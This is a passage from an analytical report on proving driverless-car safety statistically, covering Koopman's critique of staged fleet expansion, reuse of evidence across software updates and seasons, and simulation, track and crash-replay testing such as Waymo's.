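An accident later on is harder to interpret. The same car would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one accident in its first 10 million kilometres and an even chance by 70 million. A car ten times as dangerous would have a 37 per cent chance of no accidents in its first 10 million. An accident at around that distance could therefore involve either a safe car that was unlucky or a dangerous one that had been lucky until then, and Bishop and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish between the two. After several hundred million kilometres, a fleet would have enough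 accidents for ordinary statistics to work, provided the accident rate was stable.

Other models allow confidence to recover after a failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes that driving software cannot be expected to be free of faults. In its examples, confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit could eventually approach certainty even after failures. But a developer would normally try to remove the cause of an accident, and so would no longer be operating the same system. Bishop and colleagues warn that such repairs to a machine-learning system might only make its failure rate fluctuate, without lasting improvement.

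### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for almost 30 years, thinks that expanding a fleet in stages based on its record puts the public at undue risk. In his 2022 talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he made this criticism of developers who use early mishap-free testing to justify more testing, and of those who argue from the start that their system is "probably perfect". He saw the same problem in releasing software updates to a fleet in phases.

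Part of the objection is about who bears the risk. Before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, Koopman wrote that, for safety purposes, there is no such thing as "testing" without a driver. Without a driver to correct the car, any mistake it makes can cause a crash, whatever the company calls the trip. Koopman worried more about pedestrians and scooter riders than about passengers, whom the car's structure and airbags protect.

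A small fleet can also look safe when it isn't. Koopman pointed out that ten cars could run for a long time without a crash even if they drove much worse than a human. Suppose the cars cause one death per 10 million miles, about ten times the human rate, and each drives 50,000 miles a year. Ten of them would have a 95 per cent chance of completing a year without a death. If the company then put 10,000 on the road, it should expect about 50 deaths in the following year.

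Bishop and colleagues' formula would not support that expansion. The ten cars drove 500,000 miles in their clean year, so with *k* = 5 the horizon is 2.5 million miles. A fleet of 10,000 would drive that far in less than two days. The two sides agree on this point, because the formula sets a numerical limit on the inference that Koopman objects to. They also agree about early accidents. Koopman wrote that an injury while Tesla had only a few tens of vehicles on the road would signal a big safety problem.

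Koopman does not oppose starting small, either. Koopman's company, Edge Case Research, recommended limits on operation and a phased deployment to manage the risks of autonomous vehicles. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman wrote that Waymo looked "a lot smarter" for expanding more slowly than some of its rivals. A small fleet limits how many people a bad design can hurt, and that benefit doesn't depend on inferring anything from the fleet's record.

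### Where the two sides still differ

In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of rare situations into regular problems. A fleet of ten might look successful if it avoids hitting things, while a fleet of 100 starts to encounter wet concrete and towed vehicles. When Waymo had around 1,000 cars, one couldn't handle a road closure caused by a grass fire in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a police officer had to get in and move it.

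The formula can account for some of this. An event that happens at a constant rate of once in ten million miles will occur more often in a larger fleet, which is why the horizon is measured in miles rather than years. But the formula treats 1,000 cars driving for a day as equivalent to one car driving for 1,000 days. Several robotaxis that stop together can block a street, while one may only slow traffic. That risk comes from the size of the fleet, so a pilot of ten cars spread across a city might never reveal it.

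The assumption of constant conditions came up again in December 2025, when members of a mailing list for safety engineers discussed the RAND study of test mileage. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected that every software update and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. Strigini (2025) agreed that the assumption is normally wrong, but defended calculations that use it. If a claim fails even when all the past evidence is assumed to be relevant, it is certainly too optimistic. This is a good defence of using the formula to reject an expansion, but not of using it to justify one.

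Bishop and colleagues argue more broadly that doubt remains whatever method a regulator uses. In a talk, *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (2023), they imagined a proof that a system fails at most once in a million missions, with a 90 per cent chance that the proof is sound. If it isn't, nobody knows how likely the system is to fail, so the risk of failure on the first mission could be as high as one in ten. They cited the Boeing 737 MAX as a case in which disaster followed approval. They want regulators to admit this risk, monitor new systems strictly and limit the exposure of the whole fleet while the evidence accumulates.

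This is more honest than treating approval as proof of safety, but it doesn't answer Koopman's main objection. The formula needs a value for *P*, and nobody has shown how to justify a high one for a driverless car on public roads. If a developer starts with a low value instead, the risks of successive stages add up. For example, the assessor who is only 50 per cent sure of the design might allow the total driving to grow by a fifth at each stage, with 95 per cent confidence each time. After ten stages the fleet has driven about six times its original distance, but the formula, applied to all ten stages together, guarantees only a 65 per cent chance that they pass without a mishap.

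A regulator who uses this method should therefore limit the risk of the whole planned expansion as well as that of each stage. The regulator would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable for people who never agreed to take part, which no calculation can settle. A modest remaining risk is easier to defend in a mine, where the operator can train the workers and keep everyone else out, than in Austin, where pedestrians have no such protection. Koopman would make each expansion depend on the strength of the safety case instead of the accumulated mileage, a proposal that a later section discusses.

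## What earlier evidence is worth after the software or setting changes

Koopman's point that every update could invalidate earlier experience matters most to a company that is growing quickly. It retrains its software every few weeks and keeps expanding to new cities, roads and weather conditions. Most of its driving record therefore comes from software versions it no longer uses, in a mix of conditions that no longer matches its service.

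### Six weeks of driving per release

Suppose a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis drives 3 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each release gathers 18 million miles before the next replaces it. The table compares this distance with the distances that Kalra and Paddock and the conservative Bayesian method gave for various claims.

| Claim about one release | Miles needed | Weeks needed | Share that one release gathers |
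|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no worse than the human one, after no deaths | 275 million | 92 | 7% |
| The same, with 90 per cent prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer | 69 million | 23 | 26% |
| 20 per cent fewer reported injuries than human drivers | 161 million | 54 | 11% |
| 20 per cent fewer reported crashes than human drivers | 65 million | 22 | 28% |
| Injury rate no worse than the human one, after no injuries | 3.9 million | 1.3 | All of it |

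Six weeks without a death would support only the claim that a release has fewer than one death per 6 million miles, a limit about 15 times the rate for human drivers. A release twice as deadly as human drivers would have a two in three chance of going six weeks without a death.

The company could gather 275 million miles in six weeks with about 46,000 cars, but all of them would run the new software before anyone had evidence about it. Or it could keep each release in use for almost two years, which would give it a proper record but leave known faults on the road while the miles accumulated.

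### Keeping or discarding the old record

If the company added the releases together, the combined record would describe their average safety rather than the safety of the latest release, the one carrying passengers. After 15 releases without a death, the company would have 270 million miles, and two weeks of driving with the sixteenth would take the total past 275 million. Even if the sixteenth release were ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would have a 52 per cent chance of getting through those two weeks without a death.

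The opposite policy is to discard earlier evidence after every change. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, comes close, accepting operating experience only from an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider it reasonable to object that this is too strict. A small change can drastically reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant. It is hard to work out how much less relevant it has become.

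A strict rule can also reduce safety. If fixing a known fault meant discarding all of the company's earlier evidence, the company would have a reason to delay the fix.

### The "no worse than the existing system" argument

Several industries already judge a new or changed system by comparing it with an existing one. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and US regulators clear many medical devices as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what belief in such equivalence adds to a reliability claim.

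They considered an old system A and a replacement B that does the same job in the same surroundings, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Let *X*ₐ and *X*ᵦ be the unknown probabilities that A and B fail when something calls on them. The assessor states one belief that links the two:

P(*X*ᵦ ≤ *X*ₐ) = *φ*

In words, the assessor is confident to degree *φ* that B is no worse than A. The rest is conservative Bayesian inference.

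Suppose the assessor is 99 per cent sure that A fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent sure that B is no worse. Before any tests of B, the worst-case estimate of B's failure probability is 11 per cent, because the assessor's remaining doubt includes the possibility that B fails on every demand. Ten successful tests reduce the estimate to 0.5 per cent, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1 per cent.

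More tests then barely lower the estimate, which can never fall below one failure in 1,000 because the assessor's beliefs allow B to be exactly as good as A, and A to be exactly as good as its bound. Littlewood and colleagues found that this limit disappears if the assessor can assign some probability to A having no faults at all. If that probability is 50 per cent, 10,000 successful tests lower the estimate to about four failures in 100,000. An assessor might be able to justify that belief for simple reactor software, but could hardly justify it for a pedestrian detector.

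They also warned against using the probability distribution for A's failure rate as the starting point for B, even when the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. In one of their examples, A's failure probability averages about one in 1,000. After 100,000 successful tests of B, this seemingly cautious shortcut gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, but the true worst case is 26 in a million. The shortcut is optimistic because it treats the tests as evidence that B is extremely reliable, while the assessor is certain only that B is at least as good as A.

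### What would justify the belief

The value of the earlier evidence depends on *φ*, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had expressed it as a number. Like Salako and colleagues, they did describe changes that could support it.

| Change | Reason to expect no loss of safety | How the belief could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers fix known faults and alter nothing else | Some earlier failures can no longer happen | The fix introduces a new fault |
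| A better development process produces a replacement | Its products are usually more reliable | This one is unusually poor, or the old one was unusually good |
| Engineers add an independent safety monitor | The new system should fail only where the old one did | The monitor interferes with the rest of the system |
| A more reliable part replaces an old one | It meets its specification more often | The specification doesn't describe what the system needs |
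| The same system moves to an easier setting | Difficult situations are rarer there | Someone has misjudged which situations are difficult |

The last row covers a change of setting, and the same mathematics applies. Littlewood and colleagues gave the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the belief being wrong. Its designers reused the inertial platform, which tracks a rocket's motion, from Ariane 4 because they wrongly assumed that the new rocket would be no more demanding.

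Experience shows that ordinary bug fixes succeed more often than they make things worse, so Littlewood and colleagues suggested 50 per cent as a cautious value of *φ*. That is defensible, but far too low to be of much use to a robotaxi company.

Retraining a neural network doesn't fit any row well. Like a bug fix, it is usually meant to correct something. But retraining can change the network's response to any image, whereas a bug fix leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

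### What the belief saves a driverless fleet

Zhao and colleagues applied the argument to cars in 2020. In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The company then releases version B or sends the same car to a new city. How far the car must then drive to give the same confidence depends strongly on *φ*.

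| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | None |
| 99 per cent | About 19 million |
| 80 per cent | About 170 million |

The 19 million miles are almost exactly the distance the imaginary fleet drives between releases. With 99 per cent confidence in every update, the company could regain the claim for each release at about the time the next one arrived. Until then, passengers would be riding in a vehicle that did not yet meet the company's standard of proof.

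Version B needs 170 million miles, when version A needed only 69 million, because the calculation for A started from 90 per cent confidence that A was 100 times safer than human drivers. The calculation for B starts only from the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. A company with direct evidence about B should add it to the calculation.

Doubt also builds up over a series of updates. If the company is 99 per cent confident that each update, taken separately, has not made the vehicle worse, after 16 updates it can guarantee only 84 per cent confidence that the vehicle is no worse than at the start. At 95 per cent per update, the guarantee falls to 20 per cent.

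### When a longer old record hurts

More miles with the old version, A, can reduce confidence in the new version, B. The belief that B is probably no worse than A doesn't specify when B would be worse. The worst-case calculation assigns the chance that B is worse to the case that most lowers confidence in B, where A is almost perfect and B just misses its target. Each further clean mile with A makes it more likely that A is almost perfect, and so makes this case more likely too.

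Salako and colleagues calculated when additional miles in a car's old record stop strengthening the case for the new version and start to weaken it. They assumed 95 per cent confidence in the improvement and 90 per cent confidence that each version meets its engineering goal. The change came at about 460 or 475 million miles, depending on how they expressed these beliefs.

This result follows from the stated belief, but engineers often know enough to justify a stronger one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) therefore studies "unconditional improvement", in which the assessor is confident to degree *φ* that B is no worse than A, however safe A turns out to be. Adding an independent monitor to an existing vehicle could justify this belief, because the reasoning concerns that particular pair of systems. A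 better development process would not be enough, because it shows only that its products are better on the whole.

Under the stronger belief, more experience with A always helps in the paper's examples, but only up to a limit set by *φ*, the assessor's confidence in the update. With an unlimited clean record for A, the guaranteed confidence in B follows the single-vehicle formula from the section on failure-free driving, with *φ* in place of the prior confidence *θ*.

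With *φ* at 90 per cent, the new version would still have to drive 69 million miles for 95 per cent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. With *φ* at 94 per cent, it would need about 18 million miles, which is one release period for the imaginary fleet, and at 95 per cent it would need none. The company now has to justify a few percentage points of confidence instead of gathering miles, and the miles can't provide that justification.

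Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues caution that changing a vehicle to improve its performance doesn't necessarily make it safer. This applies to many software releases. For example, an update that makes a robotaxi less hesitant at junctions might shorten journeys but cause more collisions.

### From winter to summer

The newest version of the argument concerns a change of setting alone. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) imagine a driverless car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The roads and software stay the same, but the frequency of rain, darkness, glare and heavy traffic changes, so they treat each season as a separate target operational domain with its own probabilities for each kind of scenario.

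The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, and starts with these beliefs:

- The car fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000, with 80 per cent confidence.
- The car fails in at most one summer scenario in 10,000, also with 80 per cent confidence.
- Summer is no worse than winter, with 90 per cent confidence.

Adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, which is the reason for the last belief.

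According to the paper, 200 summer scenarios without a failure give 84.4 per cent confidence in the claim with no winter record. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9 per cent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that these 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The gain levels off as the winter record grows, and adding summer scenarios raises confidence faster than adding winter ones.

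The exchange rate between winter and summer scenarios looks plausible, but the confidence figures may be too high. Salako and colleagues had already published a worst-case formula for the same combination of beliefs. With these inputs, it gives about 85 per cent confidence instead of 90, and makes 1,000 winter scenarios worth about 160 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, confidence under this formula peaks at about 86 per cent after roughly 2,200 winter scenarios, then drops to 76 per cent after 10,000. The levelling off that the 2026 paper plots for up to 1,000 winter scenarios may therefore not continue beyond that range.

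The example is also favourable, because the new setting is supposed to be easier and the car doesn't change. Companies usually expand into harder settings. A company that has tested in summer can't use this belief to start driving in winter, and a company that adds freeways to a city service, as Waymo has done, can't easily argue that higher speeds are no more dangerous. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

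Even applying winter evidence to summer requires more than weather figures. Suppose the car fails in one adverse scenario in 1,000 and one ordinary scenario in 10,000. Its overall failure rate is then 2.3 per 10,000 in winter and 1.8 in summer. But summer may bring more cyclists and more children playing outside. If that doubled the failure rate in ordinary scenarios, the summer rate would be 2.7 per 10,000, higher than in winter even though adverse scenarios are rarer. The assessor therefore has to know which scenarios are difficult for the car, and people are poor judges of that for a learned component, as Ryan and McDermid argued. The 90 per cent confidence is also still a judgement, because it cannot be calculated from the 14 and 9 per cent shares of adverse scenarios.

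### Extrapolating a trend across updates

An analyst can measure how fast a system is improving over a long series of versions instead of comparing just two. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues tried this on 51 months of Waymo's public road tests in California, for which the company had reported 528 disengagements.

Zhao and colleagues used software reliability growth models, developed for conventional programs. These models assume that each failure leads to a repair, so the gaps between failures tend to lengthen. An analyst fits a model to the past gaps and predicts the next one. They ran eight such models, compared each prediction with what happened next, and corrected the models for their past errors. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so they placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated the analysis to check that the random placement didn't distort the results.

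Most of the uncorrected models were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. After correction they agreed much better, and the best estimate at the end of the period was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. That estimate would have helped a test manager decide how many safety drivers to hire, but it has little bearing on deaths, which for human drivers occur about once in 92 million miles.

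Zhao and colleagues warned against using such a forecast to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough. That decision depends on the prediction made just after the latest update, and the update may have broken the trend. The model can't reflect the break until a failure comes surprisingly early. That might take a day or two of driving if the failures are disengagements, but if they are deaths, someone has to die first.

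In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues gave the models a smaller role. A model's forecast might supply a prior belief for the Bayesian calculation, if someone had first shown that its "99 per cent" predictions came true about 99 per cent of the time. Analysts have rarely tested the models at such high confidence levels. Analysts would also have to correct the disengagement logs for needless takeovers and missed dangers.

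### Do updates usually make the vehicle safer?

A developer could fairly reply that this is too pessimistic. Its engineers retrain the software to correct errors, test it before release and withdraw versions that perform badly. If nearly every past update improved safety, the developer could argue that the next one should be expected to do the same.

It is hard to know whether the past updates did so. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a run of successes, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), an assessor with no initial opinion would need to see 98 successful updates in a row to be 99 per cent confident that the next would succeed. At one update every six weeks, that takes more than 11 years. The company would also have to be able to tell which updates had succeeded. At the human rate, the imaginary fleet would have about 34 reported crashes during each release. If an update made crashes 20 per cent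 more common, the next release would have about 41, but chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by eight or nine, so the company could easily record a harmful update as a success.

Test data can reveal much smaller changes in the software's performance, but better software doesn't always make a safer vehicle. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They trained a neural network to drive and saved it at five stages. They tested each stage on 2,400 simulated trips, with and without a safety monitor that used lidar to detect obstacles and brake. The table shows the results with twice the usual number of other vehicles.

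| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Further training didn't improve the network steadily, since stages 3 and 4 were worse than stage 2. Stage 5 performed best alone, crashing 26 per cent less often than stage 2, but it crashed 18 per cent more often than stage 2 when both had the monitor. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor couldn't prevent.

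The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, so these numbers do not show how often the effect occurs in real fleets. Terrosi and colleagues present them as proof that it can occur. Using the stage 2 monitor results for stage 5 would have underestimated the crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over all traffic levels. A company therefore cannot measure the monitor once and assume the same protection for every later release. It has to assess the network and monitor together after each change.

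Better evidence would compare the old and new versions of the whole vehicle in the same situations. Zhao and colleagues suggest intensive simulator testing before each release, libraries of regression tests (cases that earlier versions handled correctly) and limits on what retraining may alter. They think developers who suitably restricted the training process might be able to argue that every update improves safety, but describe such an argument as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

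Regression tests seem the most practical of these. If the new version correctly handles 300,000 independent and representative encounters that the old one also handled, the 3/*p* rule supports a claim that it introduces new failures in fewer than one such encounter in 100,000. That could justify a high *φ* for a vehicle in a warehouse. On public roads, where each car might have thousands of encounters a week, one new failure in 100,000 could still be far too many. The company would also have to keep adding new cases, because engineers who see the same tests before every release will eventually train the software to pass them.

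Strong claims remain hard to prove even with methods that account for changes in the car or its use, as Strigini wrote in December 2025. A company that releases software frequently has to re-establish its prior confidence every few weeks, mostly from tests it can run before the new software reaches the road.

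## Tests in simulation and on closed tracks

Controlled tests can provide evidence about a new release before it carries passengers, because testers can stage dangerous situations rather than wait for them to occur. On a closed track, they can push a mannequin out from between parked cars as often as they like. In a simulator, they can repeat the scene thousands of times with small changes in speed and distance, then run the same tests on the next release.

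To turn a count of crashes in staged emergencies into a crash rate, testers also need to know how often such emergencies arise on the road.

### Making danger common and correcting for it

Importance sampling is a way to convert the results of dangerous tests into a rate for ordinary driving. Testers make risky situations more common than they are on the road, then give each result a weight that cancels the exaggeration. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applies it to cars that cut in ahead of a driverless vehicle:

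1. Model how human drivers change lanes, using recordings of real traffic.
2. Alter the model so that risky lane changes happen more often.
3. Search for the alteration that makes the estimate most efficient.
4. Run the tests and weight each crash by *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* on the road and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test.

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 leaves a dangerously short gap, and testers raise that share to half. To correct for this, they weight each crash by the share of its type of cut-in on the road divided by its share in the tests, which is 1/500 for short gaps. The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

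| Cut-in | Share on the road | Share in the test | Weight | Tests | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary gap | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The 10,000 tests produced 100 crashes, which have a weighted total of 0.2, or two crashes per 100,000 cut-ins. At that rate, the car would have to meet five million cut-ins in ordinary traffic to crash 100 times, so the method is 500 times as fast.

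Suppose the car also crashes in one ordinary cut-in in 100,000, perhaps because it misreads the painted side of a lorry. The true rate is then about three crashes per 100,000 cut-ins, but the 5,000 ordinary tests have only a 5 per cent chance of revealing the extra fault, so the testers would usually still report two crashes per 100,000. A single crash from this fault would have a weight of almost 2 and push the estimate to about 22. The method gives the right answer on average over many rounds, but one round can be badly wrong if the car has a weakness where the testers expected none.

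### A speed-up of 2,000 times, and its conditions

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to control the traffic around the car under test. Most of the other vehicles drive normally, but the network occasionally chooses a dangerous moment for one of them to cut in or brake. Because most driving involves no danger and so provides no information about crashes, Feng and colleagues trained the network only on critical moments. In their basic experiment, this meant skipping 99.78 per cent of the time steps.

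In that experiment, each test simulated a car driving 400 metres along a two-lane highway. The car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million tests in normal traffic and in 3.2 of every 1,000 in hostile traffic. Each crash in hostile traffic was therefore weighted, on average, as about a 20,000th of a crash. After this weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed within the precision of the experiment.

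Estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million tests in normal traffic and about 91,000 in hostile traffic, or roughly 2,100 times fewer. The distance fell from 76 million kilometres to 36,000. On other simulated highways and a roundabout, the speed-up ranged from about 940 to 2,400 times.

The team then tested a real car, driven by the open-source program Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track. A simulator generated the surrounding vehicles and presented them to the car as if they were on the track. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Feng and colleagues estimate that normal traffic would require more than 20 million tests for each track, over 100,000 times as many.

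The simulation result is better supported than the track result, because the team also ran 234 million tests in normal simulated traffic and could compare the results. Checking the larger figure, from the track, would have required 20 million track tests, which was not feasible. The study calls its estimates "unbiased", meaning only that they match simulated normal traffic on average. It varied the other vehicles and the road layout, but not the weather.

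### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo took dangerous test situations from real accidents. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues replaced human drivers with a simulation of the company's software. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed the 91 for which it had enough material. The team then excluded heavy vehicles, roads with speed limits above 45 mph and places where the road layout no longer matched Waymo's map.

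That left 72 crashes. In some of them Waymo's car could take the place of either driver, so there were 91 simulations.

| Driver that Waymo's car replaced | Simulations | Crashes avoided | Remaining crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose surprising action began the conflict | 52 | 52 | None |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 3 in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, 4 less severe than the original |

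The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a different driver with ordinary habits would also have avoided many of the crashes. For example, where a human driver had caused a crash by running a red light, Waymo's software avoided it by stopping at the light. The result does show that the software doesn't repeat those human errors.

The second row is a harder test, and the original drivers were a poor standard for judging it because the police had reported many of them as impaired. In a 2022 follow-up study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore compared the software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the developing conflict. This modeled driver is more consistently attentive than any human driver. Its response time comes from recordings of real crashes and near-crashes,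 and its result is the best outcome from braking, swerving left or swerving right.

Sixteen of the 39 simulations required hard braking or a sharp swerve. Waymo's software avoided a crash in 12 of these, including all 10 in which the model driver did. The difference is two cases, and if the software and the model driver were equally good, the software would still do better in both a quarter of the time. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the model driver. This is somewhat stronger evidence, because the software did better in all six cases in which either of them crashed. In all six, another vehicle turned left across the car's path, and the software did better mainly because it reacted earlier.

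The comparison covers only the last moments before a crash, because the model takes over from Waymo's software once the conflict has begun. It also uses a single reconstruction of each crash, with most of the surrounding traffic missing.

A more serious limit is that the sample contains only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid. A lane detector might mistake the sealed crack for a lane marking, but people would have no trouble with it, so it would never appear in a list of human crashes. A car could avoid all 72 Chandler crashes and still kill more people than human drivers do, by failing in situations that people handle easily. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that driverless cars may get into conflicts that human drivers don't, and that finding them requires other tests.

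These results describe the software of 2021 and 2022 in one suburban area. Drawing any conclusion about a current release would require running the same crashes again.

### A pass mark for each release

By late 2022, Waymo was using the model driver to decide whether new software was ready. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the more than 13,000 scenarios that the company ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. In each scenario, another road user does something surprising and the car has to respond.

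The scenarios fall into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model driver in every group, so that good results with cars could not offset poor results with cyclists. The software met this standard, which Waymo made stricter for pedestrians and cyclists by giving the model driver a faster response.

Most of the scenarios began on a closed track, where test drivers acted out the conflict at a safe distance and the car recorded it with its own sensors. Engineers then moved or sped up the other vehicles in simulation until the car had to brake or swerve. They built some scenes, such as those with high speeds or trams, entirely by computer. The whole evaluation takes several weeks, which is short enough to repeat for an important release.

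Kusano and colleagues don't weight the scenarios by how often they occur, and say they aren't trying to estimate a crash rate. They concentrate on conflicts that distinguish good responses from poor ones. They leave sensor failures, and ordinary scenes that any attentive driver would handle, to Waymo's other tests.

### Whether the simulator behaves like the road

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports that Waymo had simulated 15 billion miles by early 2021. That is more than the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to prove a 20 per cent reduction in deaths. But simulated miles are evidence of safety only if the simulator reproduces the failures that would happen on the road. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the simulator does this and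 has no other evidence about the car, no amount of simulation can guarantee more than 90 per cent confidence that the car is safe.

Waymo checks its simulator before each new driverless launch by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. The check is sensible, and few developers have published anything as specific. However, it compares totals, so the simulator could miss a collision that happened on the track, produce one that didn't, and still pass. The check also uses only soft targets, such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins, because a real collision with another car would be too dangerous, although conflicts with vehicles make up 52 per cent of the scenarios.

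Human behaviour is harder to simulate than a vehicle's braking. When a safety driver takes over, Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover, and 29 of the 47 contacts in its 2019 road data occurred only in these simulations. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company can plausibly model how other road users would react just after a takeover, but modelling their behaviour over long periods is difficult.

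The simulated normal traffic in the 2021 study by Feng, Yan and colleagues shows how a simulator can leave out dangerous situations. They built it from recordings of highway driving on dry roads in daylight, and checked that its speeds and gaps closely matched the recordings. But each lane change finished within one second, and no simulated driver could brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what Waymo's model driver can do. A lorry braking as hard as it can therefore has zero probability in this traffic. Importance sampling can't correct for that, because it gives zero weight to any situation that has zero probability in the simulation.

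Both kinds of test still involve the extrapolation to real use that Bloomfield and colleagues warned about, because track tests use mannequins instead of people and simulators use calculated sensor signals instead of real ones.

### Whether the scenarios resemble the road

Even a perfect simulator gives a misleading average if the mix of scenarios is wrong. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to measure the mismatch. They divide driving into categories, such as heavy traffic on an urban road on a rainy night. They then compare each category's share of the test set, *π*ₖ, with its share of the target operational domain, *θ*ₖ:

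*D* = ½ ∑ |*π*ₖ − *θ*ₖ|

If *D* is 0.05, any group of conditions has a share of the test set within five percentage points of its share on the road. Nobody knows the road shares exactly, so the method combines an analyst's estimates with counts from the road to give a range for *D*. A wide range means that the developer needs more road data.

The worked example uses 1,600 artificial scenarios in 32 categories, with extra bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic. The reported mismatch with road data is below 0.5 per cent, which is surprisingly small for a set that deliberately exaggerates difficult conditions. The calculation appears to use the test set's own counts as the road data, so it largely compares the set with itself. When the set is compared directly with the road shares assumed in the example, the mismatch is about 11 per cent. The formula is still useful, but the example is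 not evidence that real test sets match the road so well.

The risk can also be large when *D* is small, because *D* takes into account how common conditions are but not how dangerous they are. Suppose a test set omits a condition that makes up 0.1 per cent of driving, and the car fails 1,000 times as often in that condition as elsewhere. The omission adds only 0.001 to *D*, but about half of the car's failures occur in that condition.

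Wiesbrock proposes drawing scenarios in proportion to their real frequency. This gives an unbiased average, but a set of 1,600 scenarios would contain only one or two from the dangerous condition. Testing that condition more often and weighting the results by its real frequency would give a much better estimate, but testers would need to know how often it occurs and that it is worth testing.

### Situations nobody included

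Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on how to choose dangerous scenarios and listed coverage among the open problems. They knew of no method that completely defines an ODD. Without a complete definition, a developer cannot count the scenarios its tests have left out.

Their review also explains why dangerous scenarios are hard to find. Glare may hide the car ahead from a camera for one frame, which is usually harmless because the object-tracking software fills the gap. A short following distance may also be harmless on its own. A crash may need both at once, and a search that varies only the traffic will find the short distance but not the glare.

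Waymo used road testing to measure the gaps in its set of test scenarios. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, it reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers by safety drivers. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. Forty-six of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways that the engineers had not included. Waymo had more than ten years of road experience by then, so a newer company should expect larger gaps.

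Waymo added scenarios to cover the missing events, but the set may still be incomplete. To check, the company would have to collect a fresh batch of conflicts on the road. If the batch contained 419 independent conflicts and the set covered them all, the rule of three would support a claim that the set misses fewer than about 0.7 per cent of such conflicts.

### Claims that still need road data

| Claim | What controlled tests can show alone | What must come from the road |
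|---|---|---|
| The software has a particular fault | A failure that testers can repeat with the real car on a track | Nothing |
| The new release avoids every collision in the set that the old one avoided | The result for each scenario, if the simulator is accurate enough | Nothing for this set |
| The software responds as well as an attentive driver | The comparison for the listed conflicts | Recordings of human responses, and conflicts missing from the list |
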